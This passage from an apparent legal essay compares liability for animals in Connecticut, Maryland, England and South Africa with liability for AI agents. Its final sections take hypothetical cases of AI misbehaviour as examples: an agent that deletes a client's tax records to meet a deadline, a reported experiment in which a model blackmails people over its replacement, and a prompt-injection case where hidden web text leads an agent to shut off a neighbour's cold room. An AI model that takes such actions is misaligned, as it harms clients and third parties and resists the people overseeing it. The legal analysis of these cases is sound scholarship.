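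The "typical horse" evidence would have helped Astriab under an anomaly rule, because a horse that behaves typically has not departed from the nature of its kind. In a negligence case it hurt him, because it suggested that he should have foreseen the bite.

The family's other witnesses agreed with him about horses. A vet said that a horse cannot see what is directly in front of its nose and uses its mouth to find out what is there. Horses also groom one another with their teeth, and they nip people to get attention, especially if people have fed them treats by hand. A fire captain who had ridden all his life said that horses had been biting and kicking "since the beginning of time". An animal control officer recalled being bitten in the belly by a horse with no history of biting.

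In *Vendrella v. Astriab Family Limited Partnership* (2014), the Connecticut Supreme Court held that an owner must take reasonable care to prevent injuries that are foreseeable because of the class to which the animal belongs. It left a jury to decide whether horses have a natural tendency to bite. The majority thought the answer might have been common knowledge when people saw horses every day, but no longer was. They also doubted the court's 1914 statement that cats are by nature kindly and docile.

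The majority also let both sides argue about the class. A claimant can rely on a group narrower than the species, such as bulls rather than cattle. If the claimant proves that a whole species is dangerous, the owner can answer that his own animal, or the smaller group it belongs to, is milder.

In his concurrence in *Vendrella v. Astriab Family Ltd. Partnership*, which one other judge joined, Zarella sided with the family but did not think the jury should decide whether horses tend to bite. He thought everyone knows they do, even though few people meet horses every day. He noted that few people meet bulls every day either, yet it is common knowledge that bulls can be dangerous, and that people constantly see horses in books and films. In his view, the judge should take the fact as established and ask the jury only whether the farm had been careful enough.

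Zarella also objected that one jury might find that horses tend to bite and the next that they don't, so owners would not know what precautions the law required. He asked how the law can blame an owner for not knowing about a tendency if reasonable people disagree about whether the species has it.

Zarella has the better argument about horses. The witnesses for both sides agreed, and a fact about a whole species should not vary from case to case. His approach works less well for a class about which there is no common knowledge, such as a newly released AI model. A court needs evidence about such a class, so the majority's willingness to hear it makes more sense.

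The Connecticut General Assembly settled the matter differently in *An Act Concerning the Liability of Owners and Keepers of Domesticated Horses* (2014), which bars courts hearing injury claims from finding that a horse, pony, donkey or mule belongs to a species with "a naturally mischievous or vicious propensity". The law also presumes that the individual animal was harmless, unless its earlier behaviour had put the owner on notice. An earlier draft, *An Act Concerning Domesticated Horses* (2014), would have let a claimant rebut its presumption about danger by showing that nobody had raised or kept the animal, whereas the final version bans any finding against the species.

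The reasons were mostly economic. Governor Dannel Malloy complained that the courts had used "too large of a brush" on an entire species (*Equus*, *Connecticut Governor Files Legislation to Counter Impact of "Horses Are Vicious" Court Decision*). His office warned of higher insurance rates and financial hardship for farmers (*Gov. Malloy Says Enactment of New Law Will Protect Owners and Handlers*, 2014). Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, and it became law eight weeks after the court's ruling, although no new facts about horses had emerged. A family in the same position today would need evidence about the individual horse, as the trial judge had originally required.

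### Pit bulls in Maryland

Two years earlier, judges in Maryland had done the opposite and declared a whole breed dangerous. A pit bull called Clifford jumped out of a small, open-topped pen about four feet high and attacked a boy. Clifford's owner put him back, but he jumped out again and attacked a second boy, Dominic Solesky, who needed five hours of surgery, 17 days in hospital and a year of rehabilitation.

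Dominic's parents sued Dorothy Tracey, the landlord, whose lease allowed the tenant to keep two pit bulls. Under the scienter rule, they had to prove that she knew Clifford was dangerous, and the trial judge found too little evidence of that. In April 2012, the Maryland Court of Appeals changed the rule by four votes to three in *Tracey v. Solesky*. Under the new rule, it was enough that an owner, or a landlord able to keep the dog off the premises, knew or should have known that it was a pit bull or a pit bull cross, even without knowing that the particular dog was dangerous.

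The majority relied largely on published figures. In one veterinary report, pit bull-type dogs accounted for about a third of deaths from dog attacks in the United States between 1981 and 1992. Another study covered 228 patients treated for dog bites at a trauma centre over 15 years. The centre recorded the breed in 82 cases, 29 of which involved pit bulls. Three of those 29 patients died (about 10%), while none of the 53 bitten by other breeds did.

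These figures are some evidence that pit bull attacks are unusually severe. They are much weaker evidence of how often pit bulls attack, because hospitals treat only people whom dogs have already injured. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many pit bulls there are. The majority cited an estimate that they make up about 5% of American dogs, which an online publication had based partly on advertisements of dogs for sale. Even a breed with a high rate of fatal attacks may consist almost entirely of dogs that never kill anyone.

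Judge Greene, dissenting, complained that no expert had testified that pit bulls are inherently dangerous. He noted that the veterinary report itself warned that bite data can mislead, and that a dog's training, socialisation and sex also affect aggression. In a 1969 case, the same court had refused to hold the owner of a German shepherd liable merely because of its breed.

He also asked how anyone could tell which dogs the rule covered. "Pit bull" is a loose name for three breeds, and some experts say people commonly mistake more than 25 other breeds for them. The rule for crosses was even less clear, because the majority had not said how much pit bull ancestry was enough.

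This last objection persuaded Judge Wilner, who had voted with the majority. In August 2012 he wrote that nobody could say whether a dog with one pit bull grandparent, or great-grandparent, counted as a cross. Clifford was not a cross, so the issue had never been before the court. Four other judges agreed to remove crosses from the ruling. That made the written definition of the class clearer, but it excluded dogs that were half pit bull from a rule based on the danger of pit bulls.

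After *Tracey*, landlords began to ban pit bulls and shelters prepared for an influx of them, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2014). At public hearings, witnesses complained about the lack of a clear definition of "pit bull" and about rising rents and insurance premiums. In April 2014 the governor approved the Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2014), which was meant to undo *Tracey*. If any dog injures or kills someone, the law now presumes that its owner knew or should have known it was dangerous, though the owner may produce evidence to the contrary. For landlords, the law restored the old common law rule regardless of the dog's breed.

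Some insurers continued to use breed to assess risk. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services, one of the state's ten largest home insurers excluded losses caused by certain breeds in 2013, and two others had special underwriting standards for some breeds. Their lists included German shepherds and Siberian huskies as well as pit bulls. State Farm, the state's largest home insurer, looked at the individual dog's behaviour instead.

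### Choosing a class for its effect

Evidence that pit bulls are fierce would help a pit bull's owner under one kind of rule and harm him under another. In England and South Africa, liability depends on whether the animal departed from what is normal for its class. The owner of a fierce pit bull can argue that it behaved normally if the class is its breed, but not if the class is dogs in general. Under Maryland's 2012 rule, the same evidence made the owner liable because he had chosen to keep a breed he should have known was dangerous.

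Under an anomaly rule, liability depends on how an animal's behavior compares with what is normal for its class. If the class is narrow, such as a single breed, the law would treat owners more leniently the more dangerous the breed they chose. The owner of a Labrador that bites a visitor may be liable, while the owner of a more aggressive breed is not, because people should expect such dogs to bite.

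Narrow classes still have some merit. Owners choose dogs by breed, and a comparison with all dogs can hide useful information. Border collies, for example, were bred to herd sheep, so one that tries to round up children is behaving normally for its breed. But a broad class better protects a child the collie bites, whose parents chose neither the breed nor the dog.

Courts and legislatures seem to choose the class partly for such effects. The South African judges wanted to protect people who meet other people's animals, and a comparison with well-behaved dogs does that. In *Gloster*, Pill mentioned the social value of police dogs and accepted that his reading might leave some members of the public without a remedy under the Act. Connecticut's politicians were openly protecting farmers. The choice has limits, since English judges have to follow the definition in section 11, and a class is of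 little use if nobody can tell which animals belong to it.

Members of a class can be identified by their behaviour. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 restricts dogs "of the type known as the pit bull terrier", and in *R on the application of Dunne v Knightsbridge Crown Court* (1993), the Divisional Court held that "type" is wider than "breed" and that a court may consider how the dog behaves. This test may be sensible when the purpose is to control a type of dog, but it would be circular under an anomaly rule. If a dog counted as a pit bull partly because it attacked people, its owner could argue that attacking people was normal for a dog of its type.

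## Behaviour that is normal only in certain circumstances

Horses do not usually run through fences, but terrified horses often do. Whether a bolting horse has behaved normally for its kind therefore depends on whether it is compared with all horses or only with terrified ones. English judges have had to address this problem because the *Animals Act 1971* makes keepers strictly liable for some behaviour that is normal only in particular circumstances.

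The rule is in section 2(2) and applies to species that the Act does not class as dangerous, such as horses and dogs. The keeper has to pay for damage if all of the following are true:

- (a) The animal was likely to cause damage of that kind unless restrained, or any such damage it caused was likely to be severe.
- (b) That likelihood was due to characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or do not normally have except at particular times or in particular circumstances.
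- (c) The keeper knew of those characteristics.

Requirement (b) has two limbs. The *unusual-animal limb* covers an animal that differs from others of its species, such as Lord Justice, a horse known to be temperamental and nervous, which injured a groom who was leading him into a trailer. The *circumstances limb* covers characteristics that appear only at certain times. For example, an otherwise gentle bitch may bite anyone who comes near her newborn pups.

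Judges have complained about this wording for decades. Hale (2001), in *Mirvahedy v Henley & Anor*, quoted descriptions including "remarkably opaque" and "inept", and Cotter (2025), in *Hazel Boyd v Debbie Hughes*, admitted that he, like many others, had struggled with it. Part of the trouble came from a late change. Under the Law Commission's 1967 draft, liability depended only on whether the animal had dangerous characteristics and whether the keeper knew of them. A member of the House of Lords worried that a keeper might have to pay for damage unconnected with anything abnormal in the animal, so the government rewrote the clause to include the comparison with the species.

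### The horses on the A380

In August 1996, Andrew and Susan Henley kept a horse and two ponies in a six-acre field in Devon. One night something badly frightened all three animals. They trampled the corner of the field, broke the corner post and pushed through an electric fence and a second fence behind it. Then they ran 300 yards up a track and almost a mile along a minor road to the A380, a dual carriageway between Torquay and Exeter. The cause was still unknown by the end of the trial, though nobody thought it was likely to have been a person or a dog.

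Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from the hotel he managed. He saw a loose horse ahead and slowed from 60 mph to 30 or 40, but a second horse, which he had not seen, crashed into his car and seriously injured him. Another of the animals had collided with a southbound car shortly before. Only Tango, a Dartmoor pony, survived, and she was still frightened of passing cars the next morning.

Judge O'Malley, who tried the case in Exeter, found that the fence was adequate for these normally docile animals, so the negligence claim failed. Requirement (a) of the Act was easily met because, although a loose horse might be unlikely to hurt anyone, any injury it did cause was likely to be severe. Susan Henley readily agreed that she knew frightened horses run away and may ignore obstacles, which satisfied requirement (c).

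That left requirement (b). An expert on horse behaviour explained that a badly frightened horse may keep running long after it has escaped the threat, and that a second fright on the way makes the fear worse. The Henleys' horses had therefore behaved normally for terrified horses, so the unusual-animal limb did not apply and Mirvahedy's claim depended on the circumstances limb.

O'Malley held, with obvious reluctance, that the circumstances limb applied, but he dismissed the claim because he thought the horses' presence on the road, not their panic, had caused the accident. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Hale pointed out that the horses had run into the cars, not the cars into the horses, and that they had done so because they were still panicking. The Henleys then appealed to the House of Lords.

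### Two readings of requirement (b)

Earlier judges had read requirement (b) in two ways. On the wider reading, each limb is a separate route to liability, so a keeper can be liable for a normal animal that is dangerous only in particular circumstances. The Court of Appeal took this view in *Cummings v Granger* (1977), where an untrained Alsatian loose in a scrapyard at night attacked a woman who had come in. Lord Denning called it "just a typical guard dog", and the evidence was that any Alsatian in that position would attack an intruder. The woman established the circumstances limb but lost because she was trespassing and had accepted the risk. The claimant in *Curtis*, the bull mastiff case, relied on the same reading.

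On the narrower reading, the animal must always be abnormal for its species. Lord Justice Lloyd preferred this reading in *Breeden v Lampard* (1985), a case about a young horse called Raffles that kicked out during a hunt and broke another rider's leg. He saw no sense in making a keeper liable when the animal behaves as any other would in the same circumstances. He thought the closing words of requirement (b) were there to stop the keeper of a horse that kicks all the time from arguing that kicking is normal because every horse kicks some of the time. Lord Justice Pill later agreed in *Gloster*, the police dog case.

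The House of Lords chose the wider reading by three votes to two, and the Henleys had to pay. Lords Nicholls, Hobhouse and Walker formed the majority, and Lords Slynn and Scott dissented. Hobhouse thought the case was plainly within the words of the Act, because horses do not normally panic mindlessly or ignore obstacles. They do so only when something has badly frightened them, and only then are they likely to cause severe damage in this way. Nicholls stressed that the judges' task was to interpret the Act, because Parliament had already weighed the interests of keepers against those of victims.

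The Henleys were therefore liable even though their horses had behaved as frightened horses normally do. The relevant fact, on the majority's reading, was that horses do not behave this way at ordinary times. In South Africa, a fright from an outside cause usually excuses the owner, so the Henleys might have escaped liability there if they could have proved such a cause.

Some animal keepers disliked the decision in *Mirvahedy*. In 2008 an MP introduced a bill to narrow the circumstances limb, and Hansard (2008) records the complaint that the decision had upset the balance between keepers and the public. Courts were still applying the 1971 wording in 2025.

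### Does requirement (b) exclude anything?

The best argument against the wider reading is that it leaves requirement (b) with nothing to do:

1. When an animal does something dangerous, its behaviour either is normal for its species in the circumstances or is not.
2. If the behaviour is not normal, the animal has a characteristic not normally found in its species, and the unusual-animal limb applies.
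3. If the behaviour is normal, one can describe the circumstances in which it is normal, and the circumstances limb applies.
4. Dangerous behaviour therefore always meets requirement (b), so the requirement excludes nothing.

O'Malley had raised the problem at the trial, saying that one can always find something particular about any time or circumstance, in which case the words are no limitation at all. Nicholls accepted that the argument was cogent and that most dangerous behaviour would meet requirement (b), but denied that all of it would.

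His counterexample, which the case summary *Mirvahedy v Henley and another* quotes in part, was a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. The injury is likely to be severe, but only because cows are heavy, and they are heavy at all times and in all circumstances. The counterexample works, but it shows only that the requirement excludes dangers that come from an animal's constant physical features, such as weight. Nearly everything an animal does is intermittent, so the requirement excludes few dangers that come from behaviour.

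Lord Walker had a better answer. He agreed with O'Malley that any circumstance can be called particular, but thought that one sign of the kind of characteristic Parliament had in mind was that people can predict how animals of the species will react to a given stimulus or situation. This casts doubt on the third premise, because someone can always describe the circumstances of an accident afterwards, even when no one could have predicted how horses would behave in them.

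In *Freeman v Higher Park Farm* (2008), a hired horse bucked as it began to canter and threw its rider. Her lawyer argued that "particular" circumstances are any that are not continuous, so bucking would always qualify because horses don't buck all the time. Lord Justice Etherton gave something like a test when he said the circumstances must be ones that a person can describe and predict, and there was no evidence of when horses generally buck.

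In *Welsh v Stokes* (2007), a horse reared because it did not want to go forward and its rider could not handle it. According to Thompsons Solicitors' *Horse rider's incompetence is part of strict liability terms under Animals Act*, the Court of Appeal held that "normally" in requirement (b) does not mean "usually". Rearing can therefore be a normal and predictable reaction for a horse in that position even if most horses would not rear. This makes the English test depend less on statistics than it first appears to, but it also makes the evidence harder to judge. If one horse in twenty rears when a nervous rider urges it on, an honest expert could call the reaction either normal or exceptional.

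### How much detail to include

A judge who looks for predictable circumstances still has to decide how specifically to describe them. In *Clark v Bowlt* (2006), a horse moved from a grass verge into the road and collided with a car. She showed no sign of panic. The trial judge held the keeper liable, saying that horses have a propensity, in particular circumstances, to move otherwise than as their riders direct. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision. The Lord Chief Justice doubted that such a propensity was a characteristic, and noted that the trial judge had not said what the particular circumstances were.

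Too much detail causes a different problem. In *Lynch v Ed Walker Racing* (2017), the claimant was a stable boy riding a two-year-old colt at a walk in a string of nine racehorses. According to Park Square Barristers' *Animals Act Appeal Case Law*, something spooked the horses and several whipped round. The colt whipped left, then right, lost its footing and fell. Lynch hit his head, which affected his memory and concentration. He lost at trial, and Mr Justice Langstaff dismissed his appeal.

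Langstaff limited how exact or general the description of the circumstances can be. If it is too exact, nobody can say how other horses would behave in those circumstances, because no other horse has been in that situation. Too exact a description can also settle in advance whether injury was likely. But if the description is too general, it has nothing to do with the accident. He did not say where between these limits the right description lies, except that it must leave each part of section 2(2) with some effect.

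Lord Justice Lewison had illustrated the problem for requirement (a) a few years earlier, in *Turnbull v Warrener* (2012). Whether severe injury is likely can depend on how the accident is described. The answer is probably yes for someone who falls off a rearing horse onto a hard surface, with the horse landing on top, but it may be no if the same accident is described only as a fall from a horse.

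The choice of circumstance can also decide whether the keeper knew enough to be liable. In 2018 a horse reared and fell on its rider because of what Forbes Solicitors' *Horse rider appeal dismissed* calls a cardiovascular catastrophe. Keepers know that horses sometimes rear out of disobedience, but even experienced riders do not generally know that a failing heart or blood vessel can make a horse rear. The rider's lawyers argued that she did not need to identify the circumstance, because if horses rear only in certain circumstances, one of those must have arisen. Carr (2021), in *Ford v Seymour Williams*, rejected this. A claimant has to identify the circumstance that made the horse rear, partly because the court cannot otherwise tell whether the keeper knew about it.

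### A horse that could shy at anything

All these difficulties arose in *Boyd*. Hazel Boyd was a very experienced rider who exercised racehorses at a yard in south Wales. In June 2020 she was cantering a three-year-old called Foxy round an exercise track when he stepped three or four feet to the right and straight back. She fell, dislocating and fracturing her right elbow. Neither she nor the rider behind her had seen anything that might have startled him. She relied entirely on section 2(2) and did not allege negligence.

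Cotter first considered whether Foxy was an unusual horse, and found that he was an entirely normal racehorse for his age. Boyd said that Foxy would shy at a blade of grass, but she had ridden him well over a hundred times and had fallen only once before, during his early training. The rider behind her remembered Foxy shying with Boyd perhaps five times, and Boyd had stayed on.

The two expert witnesses, one for each side, agreed about almost everything. They agreed that any horse may shy when it perceives a threat, that the rider usually stays on, and that Foxy had probably perceived a threat, though nobody would ever know what it was. They differed slightly about injuries. Boyd's expert said that severe injury would not be surprising after a fall at 15 to 20 mph, but that the severity depended on the force of the fall, the surface and how the rider landed. The defence expert said that most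 people who fall from a cantering horse are not badly hurt.

The defence expert also produced figures from cross-country riding competitions in 2023, which covered more than 43,000 rides. There were 74 falls away from a fence in which only the rider fell. Two riders had serious injuries, two had slight injuries and 70 had none, so just under 3% of these falls caused serious injury. The ground was probably harder than the deep layer of chopped carpet on which Boyd had landed.

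These figures are better than the hospital records in the Maryland pit bull case because they include riders who fell without injury. But two injuries are too few to give a precise rate, and competition riders differ from stable staff. The figures did match what witnesses at the yard said about their own falls, and Cotter used them cautiously, as one piece of evidence among several.

The claim failed on requirement (a). "Likely" in the Act means "reasonably to be expected", and Cotter held that one would not reasonably expect a sidestep to unseat a rider, or a fall of this kind to cause severe injury, though both were possible. In assessing likelihood, he took into account that Foxy had a rider, since it would be artificial to ask how likely a riderless horse was to injure its rider. Adding more detail would not have helped Boyd, because she was a professional and the surface was soft.

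Cotter went on to consider requirement (b) in case he was wrong. Boyd argued that horses shy only in particular circumstances, namely when they perceive a threat. Cotter was not satisfied that Foxy had perceived one, even though both experts thought so. Foxy was calm afterwards and might just have disliked a change of colour in the surface. A horse that moves sideways is not necessarily frightened, although frightened horses often do this.

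Even a perceived threat would not have been enough. According to the evidence, a young racehorse may react to a patch of snow, a shaft of sunlight, a moving branch, a bird or nothing that anyone can identify. Cotter concluded that such a horse could react to something "at most times and in most circumstances", so the circumstances were not particular. He contrasted this with a horse that bolts at farm machinery or rears at a loud noise. An owner who knows of such a trigger can avoid it, insure against the risk or decide not to take the risk. Boyd's lawyer accepted that, on her argument, requirements (b) and (c) would be met whenever a horse shied, since most keepers know that horses sometimes do so for no apparent reason.

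This is hard to reconcile with the earlier cases. Nobody knew what had frightened the Henleys' horses either. In *Goldsmith v Patchcott* (2012), it was enough that "something" had startled a horse that reared and bucked. In *Bodey v Hall*, a horse shot forward for an unknown reason and tipped two women out of a trap, and one suffered a severe head injury. Pittaway (2011) held that a tendency to run away from an unknown stimulus can be a characteristic for the purposes of the Act.

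The difference seems to lie in what the evidence showed about the animal's state. The broken corner post and the long flight showed that the Henleys' horses were terrified, whatever the cause, and terror is uncommon in horses and has fairly predictable effects. A single sidestep is much weaker evidence of terror. The distinction will sometimes be hard to draw, because a court may have to infer the fright from the same behaviour that the fright is supposed to explain. But "when terrified" at least covers a much smaller part of a horse's life than "when it notices something it doesn't like".

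The result is still uncomfortable. A keeper whose horse bolts only at tractors may be strictly liable when it does, while a keeper whose horse might shy at anything is not, even though the second horse gives other people less warning. Cotter's reason for the distinction is that the second keeper cannot do much about the horse's behaviour. But strict liability is supposed to apply even when the keeper could have done nothing. The Henleys, for example, had to pay even though their fence was adequate.

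### Three descriptions of one deletion

Suppose an accounting firm has an AI agent tidy a client's records every night. One night the disk fills up and the job keeps failing. The agent has instructions to finish by six in the morning. It deletes a folder of the client's tax records, which makes room, and finishes on time. If a court applied requirement (b) to the agent as if it were a horse, the result would depend on how the court described what the agent did:

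- "It deletes files." Agents that tidy records delete files every night, so this is normal at all times. Neither limb applies, and the firm does not have to pay. The description is like the one in *Clark*, because it leaves out everything that made the act harmful.
- "It deletes files when a task is failing." Suppose tests show that agents of this kind almost never delete anything important, except when a task keeps failing. This is a circumstance that people can describe and predict, as with horses that bolt when terrified. The circumstances limb applies, and the firm has to pay if it knew of the tendency.
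- "It deletes files when a full-disk error follows an instruction to finish by six." Perhaps no other agent has ever met this combination. The client then cannot show what such agents normally do in it, and her claim fails for lack of evidence.

The third result is less final for software than for horses. Nobody can recreate the exact conditions of Foxy's morning on the track, but an engineer can sometimes restore the same files, instructions and error and run a thousand copies of the agent. If 900 of them delete the folder, the client has evidence of a characteristic. She may still lose, because the firm is unlikely to have known about such a specific tendency before the accident.

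Under a Roman-style anomaly rule, the same experiment could help the firm instead. If 900 copies out of 1,000 delete the folder, the firm can argue that its agent behaved normally for exactly those circumstances. A detailed enough description of the circumstances will make almost anything a model does look typical of that model, because the description includes whatever led to the act. On the statistical reading, a defendant could therefore escape liability by adding details until the behaviour counted as common. The normative reading rules out that defence, as it did for the deleted invoices.

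Cotter's point about what an owner can plan for suggests a workable limit on how detailed the description should be. It should include only types of situation that someone running such an agent could have recognised in advance. "When a task is failing" qualifies, since a firm could block deletions after repeated errors or insure against the loss. The exact combination of error and deadline does not, unless somebody had already found it in testing.

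## Provocation and control by others

In *Green v Naidoo and Another* (2006), a four-year-old boy touched or pulled at a dog while it was eating, and the dog bit him. The claim against the dog's owner failed because the boy had provoked the dog. The court said, in a passage Lowe quotes in *Kohl*, that a dog defending its food and its body acts in accordance with its nature, "and indeed in accordance with human nature".

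The South African action requires the animal to have acted from "inward excitement or vice", which lawyers often describe as acting spontaneously. If the animal reacted to fear, pain or provocation as any other would, it did not act spontaneously, and its owner does not have to pay.

Provocation in this sense doesn't require anyone to be at fault. South African law treats a child of four as incapable of negligence, but he can still provoke a dog. In *Thysse v Bekker* (2006), Judge Jones of the High Court of South Africa thought an animal could even be provoked purely by chance. He also noted that the limit gives some relief to owners, who may have done nothing wrong and would otherwise have to pay for all the damage their animals did.

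### How much a dog has to put up with

Almost everything an animal does follows some stimulus, so judges have to decide which stimuli excuse the owner. In an 1893 case, a dog bit a girl who stepped on it as she entered a tent, and her parent's claim failed. In a later case, a man stepped on a dog's tail as he walked into a bar. The dog yelped, and when he bent down to pat it, it bit him in the face. His claim also failed.

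*Thysse* reached the opposite result. Ten-year-old Werner was building tunnels in the sand at a beach in Port Elizabeth while his uncle's border collie, Prins, kept interfering with them. Werner shouted at Prins, went towards him, tripped in a tunnel and fell on him with outstretched hands. Prins bit Werner in the face, tearing his right nostril, then stopped at once and behaved normally.

The uncle called a professor of animal behaviour, who said that the bite was instinctive and the only way the dog could have reacted. Jones accepted that this might explain the bite, but said that the court had to apply a legal test rather than the professor's scientific one. Under that test, a house pet that knows the children well should suppress any instinct to bite them during play. Prins had probably been frightened, but that did not excuse his owner, and Jones would have decided the same way if Werner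 had approached menacingly.

A tug during a meal does not obviously provoke a dog more than a ten-year-old falling on it does. The difference seems to be that people expect a family dog to tolerate rough play but teach children to leave a dog alone while it eats.

An owner can be liable even when the victim hurt the animal first. In a 1986 case that Jones relied on, a dog attacked a man's dog, then bit the man when he hit it with a stick to separate them. The judge held that the attacking dog had acted contrary to its nature, although the blows had apparently hurt it, because it had started the attack and the man was reasonably protecting his own dog.

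The Eastern Cape High Court's *Trolip v Wattrus* (2016) concerned a much slighter stimulus. A visitor had walked a 60-kilogram boerboel, a South African breed of mastiff, up and down a driveway on a choke chain about a dozen times. When he bent to take the chain off, a neighbour's dog barked. The boerboel leapt at the wall, then turned on him and tore off his ear. Its owner said the dog hated the chain, but Judge Hartle believed the visitor, who blamed the barking. She readily regarded an attack set off by a bark as contrary to the dog's nature. *Barking up the Wrong Tree* lists provocation by another animal among the recognised defences, so the bark must have been too slight to count as provocation.

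### Who has to prove the provocation

If a victim shows that a dog bit her without apparent cause, the court may infer that the dog acted contrary to its nature. The owner must then prove provocation or some other outside cause on the balance of probabilities.

In *Makhubela v Deyzel* (2017), a dog owner had too little evidence to persuade the North Gauteng High Court that thieves had provoked her dogs. Susan Deyzel kept two boerboels behind a fence at the shop where she worked. One morning, one of her dogs attacked Joyce Makhubela, who was walking to the shop with her baby, and bit them both. Thieves had broken in the night before, and Deyzel argued that they must have excited the dogs, which had seemed confused that morning. The judge pointed out that nobody knew what the thieves had done to the dogs, or even whether the dogs had been awake, so Deyzel had to pay.

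The Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa was equally strict about the supposed intruder in *Van Meyeren*. The trial judge had accepted that somebody must have broken the locks, partly because he could not reject the owner's evidence that the gate had been locked. Wallis said this was wrong. A court need not accept an improbable story just because nobody has offered a better one, and if the cause remains uncertain, the owner has failed to prove his defence.

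This rule would suit AI quite well because a company that runs an AI agent can keep a record of every message and web page the agent receives, whereas Deyzel could not find out what had happened to her dogs overnight. The company would lose if it kept no record, or if the record contained nothing that could explain the agent's behaviour.

### Outsiders and custodians

Sometimes the owner blames a third person. The leading case is *Lever v Purdy* (1993), decided by the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa. In September 1986, while Lever was overseas, a man called Cohen was living in his Johannesburg house and looking after his vicious dog. Cohen asked Purdy, who sold and repaired televisions, to come and adjust a set. Purdy asked him to lock the dog away first, but Cohen didn't. When Purdy put his hand on the gate and shouted for Cohen, the dog seized the hand and dragged him through.

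A lower court had held that Cohen's negligence could excuse Lever only if it had excited the dog or caused it to bite. The appeal judges disagreed. Acting Chief Justice Joubert found two groups of cases in the Digest in which a third person's fault excuses the owner:

- An outsider provokes the animal, for example by hitting, wounding or scaring it, and so causes it to do harm.
- A person in charge of the animal negligently fails to control it. Ulpian's example is a dog that breaks away from someone who has it on a lead, if another person could have held it better or if it should never have been taken there.

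In both situations the victim has to sue the third person for negligence. Purdy had already settled with Cohen for nothing, so he received none of the 21,382.71 rand that the parties had agreed on as his damages.

Van Meyeren asked the court to go further and excuse an owner whenever the harm would not have happened without a third person's negligence. Wallis refused because a person who provokes a dog directly causes the bite, while someone who opens a gate only gives the dog more opportunity to bite. Even with the gate open, the harm might never follow, because the owner could come home and round up the dogs before they met anyone.

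Wallis's distinction works well for the provoking outsider but less well for Cohen. Joubert said that Cohen had given the dog the opportunity to bite but had not caused it to do so, which is also true of someone who leaves a gate open. The better reason for treating Cohen differently, which Wallis also gives, is that responsibility for the dog had passed to Cohen. The owner is therefore excused in two separate cases, when somebody acted on the animal and when somebody took the owner's place and was negligent.

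Wallis was not sure the second excuse is fair. House sitters are often students or retired people who, unlike an insured owner, could not pay a large claim. The Western Cape High Court also read the excuse narrowly in a later case, *Muller v De Waal and Another* (2023). A couple had asked Margaretha Muller, a dog sitter, to feed their dogs while they were away. One of the dogs, Bentley, forced his way past her to get at another and injured her hand. The couple argued that she had control of the dogs. The judge held that she had agreed to feed them "without assuming general control", and made the couple pay in full.

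### A substitute for spontaneity

If the spontaneity requirement were read literally, to mean behaviour without a stimulus, nobody would ever be liable under an anomaly rule for AI. Every output of a language model is a response to some input, even if only a system prompt or an error message.

The dog cases suggest a substitute. A court could treat harmful behaviour as spontaneous if it was a response to a stimulus that would not make a well-behaved system act that way. The bark in *Trolip* and Werner's fall were both stimuli of this kind. In the blackmail experiment that the Law Commission describes, the news that a model faced replacement would be no excuse, because a well-behaved system would not blackmail anyone over it.

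The substitute makes the requirement largely redundant, because it repeats the normative reading of "contrary to nature". Jones used a single test in *Thysse* when he asked what a well-behaved dog would have done in that situation. But treating provocation as a separate issue still has some practical use, because the owner must prove it and a separate inquiry draws attention to anyone else who ought to pay.

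A more serious difficulty is that some allowances the law makes for dogs make little sense for software. The court in *Green v Naidoo* excused Taz's owner because both animals and people defend their food and their bodies, but nobody thinks an AI agent should hit back at a customer who insults it. An allowance for deception does make sense, because a sensible employee sometimes falls for a good forgery, and a well-behaved AI system presumably would too.

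The defence needs a standard for how convincing the forgery must be. If a well-behaved system had to detect every trick, provocation would never excuse anyone. If it only had to resist what most current systems resist, the defence would get stronger as those systems got worse, which was also the problem with the statistical reading. The standard could instead depend on the system's work, as the standard for the mule in *Edwards* depended on its work in city traffic. An agent that reads e-mails from strangers should then withstand the tricks that strangers commonly try, while one that reads only its own firm's stock lists could reasonably be less robust.

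### Requests, tricks and fine-tuning

The company cannot call an ordinary request a provocation, even if the request is clumsily worded. A customer who asks an agent to remove duplicate files is like the person who pats Ulpian's horse. But if she clearly told the agent to delete everything in the folder, it did what she asked and did not act anomalously.

Deliberate misuse is harder, because the victim may be someone other than the user. Suppose a user spends an evening getting a shop's chatbot to accuse a local builder of fraud, then publishes the result. If the user claimed for being upset by the output, his own conduct would defeat the claim, as it does for someone who goads a dog, but the builder did nothing to provoke the chatbot.

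Under the first excuse in *Lever*, the builder could sue only the user. Under the substitute test, the result would depend on what the user had to do to get the accusation. If the chatbot made it the first time he asked, the shop should be liable as well as the user, because a well-behaved system would not have made it. If he had to deceive the chatbot in a way that would have fooled any well-behaved system, the shop has a good case for being excused.

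South African law already allows a victim to sue both a wrongdoer and an owner in some cases. Wallis cites an example from Voet in which a man who knows that a horse is apt to kick tricks another man into approaching it. The victim may sue both the trickster and the horse's owner, since the trickster did not provoke the horse.

A third person can also influence an agent without using it. Suppose the agent in the cold-room case reads a web page every evening to find the next day's electricity prices, and somebody has hidden text in the page telling any agent that reads it to shut off the neighbour's cold room. If the agent obeys, this looks like provocation by an outsider, because the text acted on the agent. If an intruder instead used a stolen password to remove a limit on what the agent could switch off, and the agent later shut off the room for no apparent reason, the intruder would be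 like someone who only opened an animal's gate. The distinction is less sharp for software, though, because an agent often receives a description of its permissions as part of its input, so changing the permissions may also change the stimulus.

The hidden text should not normally excuse the wholesaler. A well-behaved agent that is looking up prices treats the page as information, not as instructions. Hostile text is also a known hazard of the web, as traffic is of city streets. The wholesaler could best argue that the text imitated the wholesaler's own instructions so well that no well-behaved agent could have told the difference. Even then, the neighbour would probably never find the person who wrote the text, so excusing the wholesaler would leave him with a worthless claim, as happened to Purdy in *Lever*. A legislature could reasonably decide that anyone who lets an agent act on what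 it reads on the open web must bear this risk.

Fine-tuning differs from all of these because it changes the model itself, so its effect lasts. Suppose a travel company fine-tunes a model on records of its sales calls to make it more persuasive, and the model starts lying to customers about refunds. This is more like training a dog to be fierce than kicking it once. The company can hardly defend itself against a customer's claim by arguing that its own training provoked the model.

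The developer has a better defence if it can show that its original version does not lie about refunds. Engineers could test this by giving both versions the same questions many times. The result may be unclear, because fine-tuning can strengthen a tendency the original already had or alter behaviour the travel company did not mean to change. Whether the altered model still belongs to the same kind is a separate question.

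### Who is the keeper?

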